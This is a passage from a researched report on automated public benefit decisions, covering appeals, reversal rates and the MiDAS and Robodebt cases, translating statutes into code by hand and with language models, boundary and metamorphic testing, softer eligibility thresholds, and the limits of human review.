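People who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The dissenting judge wrote that claimants could not see the agency's information at their hearings because MiDAS was inaccessible and no paper copies existed. Sometimes the agency didn't attend. Carolyn Hayes of Ypsilanti said in WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* that nobody from the state came to her hearing, where the judge ruled that she had not committed fraud.

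### How few Dutch decisions reached a court

The Dutch risk model selected nearly 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in most of these cases. The selected applications led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, or roughly one objection for every 16 unfavourable decisions and one court appeal for every 180.

People objected more often when they had lost more. The table covers the childcare files that the model selected, using data from the tax authority's 2024 study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*.

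| Result of the check | Files | Parent objected or asked for a review | Parent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance stopped | 100 | 30 | 21 |
| Reduced by at least 45% | 100 | 16 | 11 |
| Reduced by less than 45% | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Unchanged or increased | 200 | 6 | 4 |

At least a fifth of the stopped allowances in this sample were therefore stopped wrongly or on incomplete paperwork. The study doesn't separate the two, and a parent could win an appeal by sending a document that staff had asked for months earlier.

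The study also sampled 100 files of parents whom the recovery organisation later recognised as victims. Only 11 of these parents had objected or asked for a review, and nine of the 11 had succeeded. Some of the other 89 may have suffered their loss in a different year from the one in the file. Even so, a count of objections would have missed most of these parents. Going to court offered little more help, because until October 2019 the highest court approved the recovery of the whole allowance.

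### What a reversal rate measures

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers overturn. It depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions are wrong. Let *e* be the share of all refusals that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrongly refused person appeals, and *b* the chance that a correctly refused person does. If reviewers always reach the right answer,

reversal rate = *e* × *a* / (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

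An agency can have a lower reversal rate than another and still make more errors, because vague notices can keep wrongly refused people from appealing. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 100. Its notices are clear, so 30 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with 3 per cent of the correctly refused. Thirty appeals succeed and 27 fail, a reversal rate of 53 per cent. The second agency wrongly refuses 600 people, six times as many, but its notices are so vague that only 5 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 10 per cent of the correctly refused. Thirty appeals succeed and 40 fail, a reversal rate of 43 per cent.

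The successful appeals establish only a minimum number of errors, here 30 in 1,000 refusals. The true number can be far higher if reviewers are not allowed to consider the real problem. In Arkansas, very few appeals over care hours succeeded, because evidence of need could not change a person's tier.

In Michigan, by contrast, the Auditor General found that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 per cent. This does not mean that judges found 92 per cent of the accused innocent. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* reports that the agency withdrew about 8,500 fraud cases from the hearing system in August 2015 to check them again, which may account for some of the dismissals. A spokesperson said that only 8 per cent of the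 cases re-examined by that autumn had held up, so the two 8 per cent figures may partly describe the same cases.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which is unusual. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that people had not contested. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the uncontested findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those that staff had worked on, or about 70 per cent overall. Most of these people had still been overpaid, but had not intended fraud. The appeals were therefore a roughly accurate sign of problems with the fraud findings, although they covered only 7 per cent of them.

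The reason for a reversal is often more useful than the reversal rate. If a judge finds that a clerk mistyped one income, other claimants are probably unaffected, but a fault in the program will recur wherever the same conditions do. In an early Michigan ruling that found such a fault, Administrative Law Judge Nancy Bondar dismissed a fraud finding on 24 July 2014 and blamed "the MiDAS system's inability to read fact-finding information", according to Government Technology. The claimant's evidence should already have been in the system. The agency let the computer go on making fraud findings for another 13 months.

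### The Robodebt rulings that changed nothing

Australians could challenge a Robodebt demand in the social services division of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech from the Federal Court of Australia. The tribunal re-decided individual cases, and its members soon began to reject averaging. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

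Many of Carney's colleagues had similar doubts. The royal commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging. Members accepted averaging in another 114 cases without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful. These figures come from The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, though a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gave 424 instead of 431. The department did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar later ones. It "felt free to reject the reasoning", in the commission's words, and continued to average other people's incomes.

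A tribunal decision settles one person's debt but, unlike a court precedent, does not bind the agency in later cases. The department did not appeal the decisions it lost, which allowed it to keep using the method. It could also have pointed to the 114 decisions in its favour. But if officials honestly believed Carney was wrong, they had a good reason to appeal and get a binding answer. Carney told the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2023) that an unsuccessful appeal would have made the decisions public and could have stopped the scheme.

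Carney also thought that acting on the rulings might have limited the harm to "a few hundred people". This is almost certainly too optimistic, because the online system had been running for six months when the first ruling came, and the department expected to review hundreds of thousands of people that year. The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first decision. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the judge who approved the class action settlement thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by either heeding the tribunal or appealing.

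Some officials seem not to have known what the tribunal had decided. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Ms Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, had not read one of the main decisions. She told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three a month per employee. Even if the staff were too busy for that, a few could have sorted the decisions by the reason the department had lost, and averaging would have come up hundreds of times.

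### The Cahoo rulings

When the agency doesn't act on appeals, claimants can ask a court to rule on the whole process. In the Michigan case, a federal appeals court reached different results in two decisions, largely because the facts before it had changed.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before the government ends a person's welfare payments. The officials who ran MiDAS claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.

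In the first decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), Judge Clay wrote for a court that had to assume the claimants' allegations were true. They alleged that a fraud finding immediately ended a person's right to benefits, without adequate notice or a chance to be heard, and that most people learned of the finding after the 30 days to appeal had passed. The court held that any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful and that using a computer made no difference, so it allowed the claim to continue.

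By 2023 the lawyers had exchanged evidence, the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and four claimants remained. All four had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. It had sent each a questionnaire and notices with a right to appeal, and took no money until months or years later. A majority of the appeals court ruled that the two remaining officials had immunity because no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful. The majority expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". It did not consider the returned letters or unanswered calls, because nobody had shown that these two officials were responsible for them.

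The judges disagreed about when the harm occurred. The majority said it occurred when the agency took a tax refund or wages, which left plenty of time to appeal. The dissenting judge said it occurred when the agency made the fraud finding, which imposed a debt and barred the person from future benefits. On that view, a later appeal could not make up for a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud.

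The dissent gives the better account of how the process worked for these four people. None of them appealed within the 30 days. Patti Jo Cahoo discovered her debt on a credit report while preparing for bankruptcy, and Kristen Mendyk learned of hers when she tried to claim again three years later. But the majority was deciding a narrower question, whether two individuals should have known from past cases that the procedure was illegal, so the 2023 decision was not an approval of MiDAS's notices.

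The US$20 million that Michigan eventually paid came from a separate lawsuit under the state constitution. The claimants first needed two rulings from the Michigan Supreme Court, one on whether they had sued in time and one on whether they could get money at all, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026).

### A notice the claimant can check

In its refusal notice, the agency told Ana that her income was too high. A more useful notice would include the income figure the agency used, its source, the threshold, and how far her income was above it.

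| Item | What Ana's notice could state | What she could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Income of 2,010 in March | Her payslip shows wages of 1,960 |
| Source | Employer's file: wages 1,960, travel refund 50 | The agency counted a refund |
| Threshold | Income must be below 2,000, not counting refunds | Her real income qualifies |
| Margin | 10 over the limit | Removing the refund changes the result |

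Software with fixed rules already has the fact, the threshold and the margin when it makes the decision, so including them in the notice takes very little work. Recording the source takes more work if the database has only one field for income. The agency should also expect more appeals from people just over the limit. Those appeals will cost money, but these people's results are the most likely to be wrong.

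The margin matters less when the recorded figure is wrong by thousands. Deanna Amato needed to know the source of the figure. If the agency had explained in a letter that it had averaged her pay over the whole year, she would have known that it had counted wages from months when she was not on benefits.

A decision made by a care formula needs a longer notice. Ethel Jacobs won her federal case against Arkansas in October 2016 because the state had not adequately explained the cut to her hours. Naming a person's tier would hardly have helped. A good notice would list every answer and diagnosis that counted, and the change that would have put the person in the next tier. Someone with diabetes could then have seen that it was missing from the list. The longer list is harder to read, so the agency would need to put the deciding items first.

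Some errors don't show even in a good notice, so a challenger also needs the data and the program to find them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies lawsuits and inquiries by how much access the challengers had. It classes the cases over Robodebt, the Arkansas formula and Idaho's budget tool as full access, and all three ended with a remedy. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. The pattern has exceptions. California, for example, reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants without giving access. The pattern also doesn't prove that access caused the successes, because a strong case may itself persuade a court to order disclosure.

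### Payment while the appeal is pending

Even claimants who receive a clear notice need money while they wait for a hearing, so some programmes continue the benefit until the reviewer decides. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces one such case from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man that his benefits would stop on 31 July because his income was over the limit for a household of one. He asked for a hearing on 6 July, and the payments continued. He had acknowledged that he might have to repay what he received while waiting if he lost, and the hearing decision went against him.

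The main objection to continuing payments during an appeal is a serious one. People who lose owe the money back, so a policy meant to protect people from wrongful debts creates genuine debts. Suppose 100 people appeal against the loss of a benefit of 400 a month, each appeal takes four months, and 40 people win. If payments continue, the 60 who lose receive 96,000 they were not entitled to, or 1,600 each. If payments stop, the 40 who win go without 64,000 while they wait. Stopping payments does more harm overall if a wrongful denial is more than one and a half times as harmful as an overpayment of the same size.

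Continued payment also gives people a reason to file hopeless appeals. If another 60 ineligible people appeal just to keep the money for four months, the overpayments double to 192,000. A wrongful denial would then have to be more than three times as harmful to justify the policy. That seems plausible for a benefit that pays for food or care, but it is less obvious for a small supplement to a decent income.

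Much of the problem comes from delay, which the claimant doesn't control. A law could make the agency bear the cost of any month after the second. In the example, a person who lost would owe 800 instead of 1,600, and the agency would write off 48,000 for the original 60. The agency would also have a financial reason to decide quickly. The rule could be expensive for an agency with a backlog like Michigan's, but without it the claimants would pay for the backlog.

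Continued payment doesn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue, or former claimants, who need a pause in collection instead. In a 2017 settlement, Michigan's unemployment agency promised to keep delaying collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). A state judge later barred it from collecting overpayments from anyone who had appealed on time (The Michigan Star, *Audit*). A pause costs the agency little if it eventually collects the money, although some people will move or spend what they have in the meantime.

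Neither measure would have protected the four claimants in *Cahoo*, who missed the deadline. An agency could instead start the 30 days only when it has some sign that the notice arrived, and treat a returned letter as no notice. Some debtors would avoid their mail, so the agency would need a way to proceed after trying several times to reach them by different means.

### Reviewers who can question the rule

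The failed appeals in Arkansas are a good reason to let reviewers examine the rule as well as the answers fed into it. Carney could reject averaging because the tribunal could consider whether a debt had a legal basis. A reviewer limited to checking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong with the averages.

Letting individual reviewers question a rule leads to inconsistent decisions. Australian tribunal members accepted averaging in 114 cases and doubted it in 431, so two people with the same kind of debt could get different answers. Legal questions also take longer to review than arithmetic, and many reviewers are not lawyers. One remedy is to send any serious challenge to a rule to a small specialist panel, publish its answer, and require the agency to follow that answer or appeal within a fixed time. The Australian department neither followed nor appealed the decisions against averaging,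 which this requirement would have prevented. The remedy would not help if the panel got the law wrong, as the Dutch courts did for years with the all-or-nothing rule.

### Reopening the cases that share a defect

Once an appeal exposes a faulty rule, the agency can correct the decisions for everyone the rule affected, including people who never appealed. If the software applies fixed rules, these cases may be easy to find. For example, if Ana's appeal reveals that the software counts travel refunds as income, the agency can search for refusals in which subtracting the refund brings the income below 2,000. On the assumptions used earlier, with a refund of 50 in every file, that would be about 250 of every 10,000 monthly claims. The software could recalculate them without asking the claimants for anything.

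Robodebt debts would have taken far more work to correct, because the agency would have needed fortnightly wage records from employers. It could still have stopped collecting and sent refunds wherever income averaging was the only evidence, which is roughly what the government eventually did. Some people who had been overpaid would then have kept the money.

The usual objection to reopening cases is that decisions must be final, because an agency can't plan its budget if every old one may change. When US officials pressed Michigan to reopen cases that nobody had appealed, a state spokesman told WDET that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old. The state risked losing $100 million in federal funding, and it eventually reviewed those cases and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

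Time limits on appeals make sense for disputes about a single payslip, where the evidence disappears and only one person is affected. They are harder to defend when the agency's own program caused the error, particularly if the agency's notices never reached the people who had to meet the deadline. An exception could apply only to defects that a reviewer has confirmed, and only in the claimant's favour, so that people who did not appeal don't face new debts. The agency would have to keep old versions of its rules and the data behind each decision for as long as the exception lasts, which costs money and means holding sensitive records for longer.

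## Writing and testing the rules

By the time an appeal exposes a fault in the software, people have already gone without money because of it. An agency can find many such faults earlier by checking how its programmers turned the statute into code and by testing the code before using it to decide real claims.

### What a programmer has to settle

Under an invented statute, a parent receives 400 for any month in which their income is below 2,000. If the child has a disability, the limit is 2,600.

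A programmer can't code even this much without making choices that the statute leaves open. "Income" might include a travel refund, and it could mean one parent's income or a couple's. Lawyers disagree on such terms too. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study in which legally trained people translated the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

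The order of the instructions matters too. Suppose the program first refuses everyone with an income of 2,000 or more, and only then checks whether the applicant has a child with a disability. A parent who earns 2,300 and has a disabled child qualifies under the statute, but the program refuses the claim before it reaches the exception.

Some rules are not in the main text of the law. Bae coded the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other advantages, and compared the results with 10,901 yearly status reports by listed companies. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but a transitional provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this provision to the code raised its agreement with the companies' reports from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent.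 Benefit reforms often protect existing claimants similarly, and a system coded only from the current definition will refuse them.

### The household error in Medicaid

US states regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. They first try to renew coverage automatically from data they already hold, and ask for papers only if that fails. In 2023 many states used software that applied the correct limits in the automatic step but, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, tested the family as a whole instead of each person in it. On 30 August that year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned every state about the error.

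Members of one household can have different income limits, so it matters whether the system tests each person or the household as a whole. Suppose the limit is 1,400 a month for adults and 2,500 for children, and a mother and daughter have a household income of 1,800. The mother is over her limit and the daughter is well below hers. If the system tests each person, it renews the daughter's coverage without any paperwork. If it tests the household, the household fails because the mother is over her limit. The state then sends the family a form, and the daughter loses her insurance if nobody returns it.

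Larger families are more likely to fail an eligibility test that every member of the household must pass. Suppose a state can automatically confirm each person's eligibility 80 per cent of the time, independently of the rest of the family. If it tests people individually, 80 per cent keep their coverage without doing anything. If it tests whole households, a family of four has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of passing.

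By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had acknowledged the error. They were to restore coverage to almost 500,000 children and adults, according to America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association. Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) describes them as half a million children, but CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?* reported that CMS had no breakdown by age and would say only that the number of children was significant. The total could be too low, because Georgia was still counting the people its error had affected, or too high, because some people who regained coverage may have turned out to be ineligible once the state tested them individually.

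A family often applies on one form, so a programmer could easily treat the household as a single case. One test family with a parent over the limit and a child under it would have revealed the mistake.

### "Must" and "may" in Australia

Australians who receive unemployment payments have to search for jobs and attend appointments. People who repeatedly fail to do so enter a penalty stage, in which a third failure without a reasonable excuse can lead to cancellation of their payments. They then have to wait four weeks and apply again.

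Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for that failure "must" cancel the payment. Parliament then changed the word to "may", and the official also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. A person might have missed a morning appointment, for example, but turned up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, were unlawful. None of the 964 got the decision the law required, but some would probably have lost the payment anyway if an official had considered their circumstances, and nobody knows how many.

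The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the error to a series of assumptions. The employment department's policy team thought the lawyers understood how automated the process was, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording did. The department told Services Australia, which made the payments, that the amendment would support existing practice. Services Australia had called it "critically important" to meet and discuss the removal of "must", but it could not produce any record of how it then concluded that nothing needed to change.

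Testing didn't catch the error because the department tested the software against its business rules, the internal description of what the software should do, and those rules hadn't changed either. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations that July. It later accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, and in December 2025 the government announced money for safeguards and compensation, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

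A specification can preserve the difference between "must" and "may" by allowing a third result. Where the statute uses "must", the program cancels or continues the payment. Where it uses "may", the program stops and requires an official to choose and give a reason. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a language that can support this, s(LAW), which produces several answers when the law is ambiguous or leaves room for discretion.

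### Rules as Code and Catala

Both agencies in the Australian case had the new statute and the old program, but no document linking sentences in the statute to lines of code in the program. The Rules as Code movement aims to provide that link. Governments that adopt it publish an official version of a law that computers can process, ideally written alongside the text. New Zealand began the practice in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Most projects are still pilots. In the United States, no government agency had made its benefit eligibility code open source by early 2025.

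Catala is a programming language designed for this purpose, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in it. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes how a lawyer and a programmer work together to annotate a statute line by line. The table shows the invented statute annotated in the same way, with the code simplified into plain English.

| Statute | Code |
|---|---|
| The monthly income limit is 2,000. | limit = 2,000 |
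| If the child has a disability, the limit is 2,600. | exception to the line above: if the child has a disability, limit = 2,600 |
| A parent qualifies if their income is below the limit. | qualifies if income < limit |

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based the Catala language on default logic because statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions afterwards. In default logic, a general rule applies if its own conditions are true and none of its exceptions applies. The limit is therefore 2,000 unless the child has a disability, regardless of which line comes first in the file.

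This also helps expose gaps in the statute. Suppose parliament adds a limit of 2,300 for single parents. A single parent of a disabled child now falls under two exceptions with different limits. An ordinary program would use whichever line the programmer put last. Catala stops with an error until somebody decides which exception takes priority. If the bill is still in draft, parliament can make that decision.

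There is some evidence that careful coding finds mistakes. Bae reports that a Catala version of the French family benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an older open-source version. But Catala can't supply a meaning for "reasonable excuse", and it would have reproduced the Dutch all-or-nothing rule exactly.

### Translation by language models

Coding a statute by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, tested how well GPT-4o could turn the Medicaid and food assistance rules of several US states into code. Without the policy documents, the model got all the citizenship and work requirements right but none of the income and asset limits, which change often and vary more between states. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the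 documents. Even so, a short instruction to write the software produced unusable code, and a detailed one produced partly correct code.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its programming failures are out of date. Its failure on income limits will probably last longer, because any model will lack this year's limit unless someone supplies the current document or the model looks up the figure.

A program can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that in one experiment, 88.8 per cent of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, meaning it followed Catala's grammar. A program that wrongly set Ana's limit at 20,000 would also pass that check.

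In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had a language model try to recreate 95 decision models in use under Dutch planning law from the text of the law. Its versions were 37 to 54 per cent more similar to the originals when it also received a list of the facts to use as inputs and the results to produce. Choosing the facts is a large part of the specification, and people had already done it for this list. In the Medicaid case, the failure came from the choice of facts.

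Better models still have to choose between readings of an ambiguous law. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used nine leading models to turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver (a program that searches for inputs meeting a logical condition) then found every combination of facts for which two trees gave different answers. About half of the 304 comparable pairs of trees differed in at least one case.

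One of these cases concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four models classed it as prohibited under the EU's AI Act and four did not. The split came from different interpretations of an exception for law enforcement, which the European Commission and civil society groups also disagree about. Another disagreement came from one model's mistake. The experiment probably overstates how often careful translators would disagree, since the models were given only the single article, without guidance or case law. None of the provisions concerned benefits.

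An agency could use the same technique on benefit law. It could have two teams, or two models, code a rule independently, then give officials a list of the cases in which the versions differ. The list would omit cases that both versions get wrong in the same way. In the experiment, two models coded one provision differently, but both got the same part of it wrong.

A language model can also apply the statute to each claim directly, instead of writing code. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented statute. The researchers repeated the seven failures ten times each, and the model got them wrong every time. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. The researchers'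 company offers a rival rule engine, so it has an interest in the comparison. But even a change that improves the results is a problem for an agency, because two claimants with identical files could get different answers a month apart. Code that a model writes once stays the same until somebody changes it, and the agency can test it before use.

### Tests at the limit

Random test cases often miss errors at a threshold. Suppose a programmer writes "2,000 or less" where the statute has "below 2,000". The program is wrong only for an income of exactly 2,000. If testers draw whole-number incomes at random between 0 and 4,000, a thousand tests have a 78 per cent chance of missing that value.

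In a boundary test, the tester tries a value just below each limit, one exactly at it and one just above it, where "just" means by the smallest unit the database records. The tester then changes one other fact at a time and repeats the test. The table applies this to the invented statute, with the added rule that travel refunds don't count as income. The faulty program contains three mistakes: it pays at exactly 2,000, it rejects everyone over 2,000 before it checks for disability, and it counts travel refunds as income.

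| Wages | Refund | Child has a disability | Correct result | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | 0 | No | Pay | Pay |
| 2,000 | 0 | No | Refuse | **Pay** |
| 2,001 | 0 | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,001 | 0 | Yes | Pay | **Refuse** |
| 2,599 | 0 | Yes | Pay | **Refuse** |
| 2,600 | 0 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,601 | 0 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1,999 | 50 | No | Pay | **Refuse** |

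Eight cases reveal all three mistakes. The program gives the right result at 2,600 only because it refuses everyone over 2,000. Once a programmer fixes the exception, the program may wrongly pay people at exactly 2,600, as it already does at exactly 2,000, so the agency should rerun every test after each fix.

The same approach works on software whose code is secret. Escher and Banovic developed a method for auditing the screening tools that tell people which benefits they probably qualify for. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, the auditors generate fictional households, enter them into the tool automatically, translate the official guidelines into their own code, and look for households on which the tool and their code disagree. A disagreement may be the auditors' mistake, but it always gives a lawyer a specific household to check against the guidelines.

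### Tests that compare two results

Sometimes nobody knows the correct result for a test case, because working it out would take a lawyer hours. A metamorphic test doesn't require the correct result, because it checks a relation between two results. For example, if two people are identical except that one needs more help, that person must never get fewer hours of care than the other.

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) used such relations to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns. One covered the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. In 2020, a married couple filing together could claim it only if their income was $56,844 or less. The researchers' tool generated more than 18,000 tests of this limit within 15 minutes, and the 2020 version of the program failed all of them because it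 didn't properly check the couple's income. The 2018 and 2019 versions had passed, so the developers could have caught the fault by repeating the older tests with the new limit. The researchers also found errors when the final amount was close to zero.

These mistakes can be expensive for people who rely on the program. When an income check is missing, some families receive too much money, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite a US tax court ruling that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty.

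Testing only that more need does not bring less support can miss a serious fault. The faulty program in the table passes this test because it ignores disability altogether, so a disabled child never reduces a family's payment. The Arkansas software that left out diabetes would have passed too. A tester therefore needs a second relation, which requires disability to change the result for at least one income.

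Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, address a similar weakness in tests of income tax software. Under the brackets they use, a single person with $20,000 owes 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12 per cent to everything would calculate $2,400, yet it passes the test that a higher income never means less tax. To catch this error, the researchers compare how fast the tax rises in different ranges of income. The same check works for a taper. Between 1,600 and 2,400, every extra 100 of income should reduce Ana's benefit by 50. The check would catch a program that reduced it by only 25, which a test of direction alone would miss.

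Some relations test the law itself. For example, a relation could require that a parent who earns more never ends up with less money in total. The rules that create Ana's benefit cliff fail this test even if the code implements them perfectly. A legislature that ran the test on a draft bill would at least know that it was creating a cliff.

All these tests depend on somebody's reading of the law. If the programmer and the tester both wrongly believe that travel refunds count as income, the program will pass the tests. Bae therefore recommends comparing the code with records that somebody else produced, such as the companies' reports in Korea. For benefits this needs care, because the most obvious records are the agency's own past decisions. A program that averaged income would have matched thousands of Robodebt debts. Tribunal and court decisions are a better source, although they include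 few ordinary cases.

### Ways to soften a line

Even if a program passes every test, Ana still loses 400 when her true income rises from 1,990 to 2,010. Only changing the rule can prevent that. The table compares four designs for a month in which she earns 2,010 and the agency records it correctly.

| Design | Ana's payment | Where a sharp line remains |
|---|---|---|
| Taper from 1,600 to 2,400 | 195 | At no income |
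| Grace period of one month | 400 this month, 0 if she is over the limit again next month | At 2,000, for new applicants and after the grace period |
| Tolerance margin of 50 | 400 | At 2,050 |
| Hardship clause | 400 or 0, as an official decides | At 2,000, for anyone whose case no official considers |

A grace period continues support after someone crosses a threshold. It gives families time to adjust and filters out some random errors. On the earlier assumptions, stopping payment only after two months in a row over the limit cuts the chance of at least one wrongful denial in a year from 87 to 22 per cent for a parent who really earns 1,950. It does not filter out an error that recurs every month, so a family with such an error loses the benefit from the second month on.

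Grace periods treat people with the same income differently. At an income of 2,010, a new applicant gets nothing while an existing claimant gets 400. Grace periods are also hard to code, because the program needs each person's history. In Korea, a firm that outgrows the size limits can keep its status for three years, but only once. It was unclear whether firms that had already benefited from the transitional provision could also have the three years. Bae found 189 yearly reports for which the answer mattered. In 130 of them, companies had reported their status as if they could not have the extra years.

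A tolerance margin lets an agency ignore small amounts of income over the limit. The usual objection is that this only moves the threshold. If the agency pays everyone with a recorded income below 2,050, a parent with 2,049 gets 400 and a parent with 2,051 gets nothing, so the benefit cliff is as steep as before.

A margin works better against errors in the records, if the legal limit stays at 2,000. With the same random errors as before, the chance of refusing a parent who earns 1,990 falls from 42 to 12 per cent. The people who now have about an even chance of refusal earn about 2,050. They don't qualify, so refusing them isn't wrongful. Among 10,000 claimants, wrongful denials fall from 100 to about 21, while payments to people over the limit rise from 100 to about 271. The agency makes 171 more overpayments to prevent 79 wrongful denials, which is worthwhile if a wrongful denial does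 more than about 2.2 times as much harm as an overpayment. The agency also has to promise not to reclaim the extra payments, or it will create debts for the people it overpaid.

A taper answers the objection completely, because a small change in income then has only a small effect. The Dutch courts did something similar for missing proof in 2019, when they let parents receive an allowance in proportion to the costs they had paid. But a taper works only for support that an agency can divide, such as cash, and an agency can't easily give somebody half of a health insurance policy. Several tapers can also add up. If Ana also received a housing benefit that fell by 50 cents for every extra unit of income, she would gain nothing from extra earnings in the range where both tapers applied.

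A hardship clause can deal with cases that no drafter foresaw, such as a missing document or an unregistered childcare provider, but it protects only people whose cases reach an official with time to consider them. In the Australian cancellations, for example, Parliament had given officials discretion, but the software included no step at which they could use it.

US disability law gives officials discretion when an applicant is just below an age threshold. When they decide whether someone can be expected to take up other work, they consider the person's age category, and older applicants generally qualify more easily. Under 20 CFR 404.1563, officials may not apply these categories mechanically in a borderline case. If an applicant is within a few days to a few months of reaching an older category, and using that category would lead to an award, officials must consider using it in light of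 all the other facts.

The regulation sets no exact number of months, so it doesn't create a second sharp line at the edge of the margin. But as a result, two officials may treat the same applicant differently, as US disability examiners already do. A program that calculates age from a date of birth will apply the categories mechanically unless its specification includes exceptions. The program could easily find every applicant within, for example, six months of the next category and check whether the older category would change the result. An official would then have to weigh the other facts.

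## Human review and outside oversight

Michigan used its fraud detection system, MiDAS, to accuse some people of fraud without any employee looking at the case and others after an employee had worked on it. The state later reviewed both groups, and the results give some idea of how much protection the employees provided.

### What Michigan's reviews found

The Associated Press (2017), citing the member of Congress who had asked for the review, reported that Michigan reviewed 22,427 findings made by the computer alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent. The much-quoted error rate of 93 per cent probably comes from this review. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had also reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff had taken part, and had overturned 47.5 per cent.

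The employees did not necessarily halve the error rate, because nobody divided the cases between them and the computer at random. Staff may have received the cases in which a claimant or employer had sent something to read, while the computer finished those in which nobody had replied. The second review was also only half complete. Staff probably did prevent some false accusations, but the agency's final error rate for findings that nobody had appealed was still 44 per cent where staff were involved, compared with 85 per cent for the computer alone.

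Only 5 per cent of the reversals in the staff group, about 340 cases, happened because there had been no overpayment. In 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the decision and was already on file.

Most of the remaining reversals involved averaged wages. The employees had applied the same branching rules as the computer, often to the same averaged figures, so they had little chance of reaching a different answer. In a February 2017 settlement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants and to obtain wage records that it could tie to a particular week, both of which give employees information that MiDAS lacked.

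### Why reviewers agree with the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. In a benefit office, it can be rational. If 98 of every 100 recommendations are right, an official who approves them all without reading will rarely get into trouble, while one who departs from a recommendation has to explain why.

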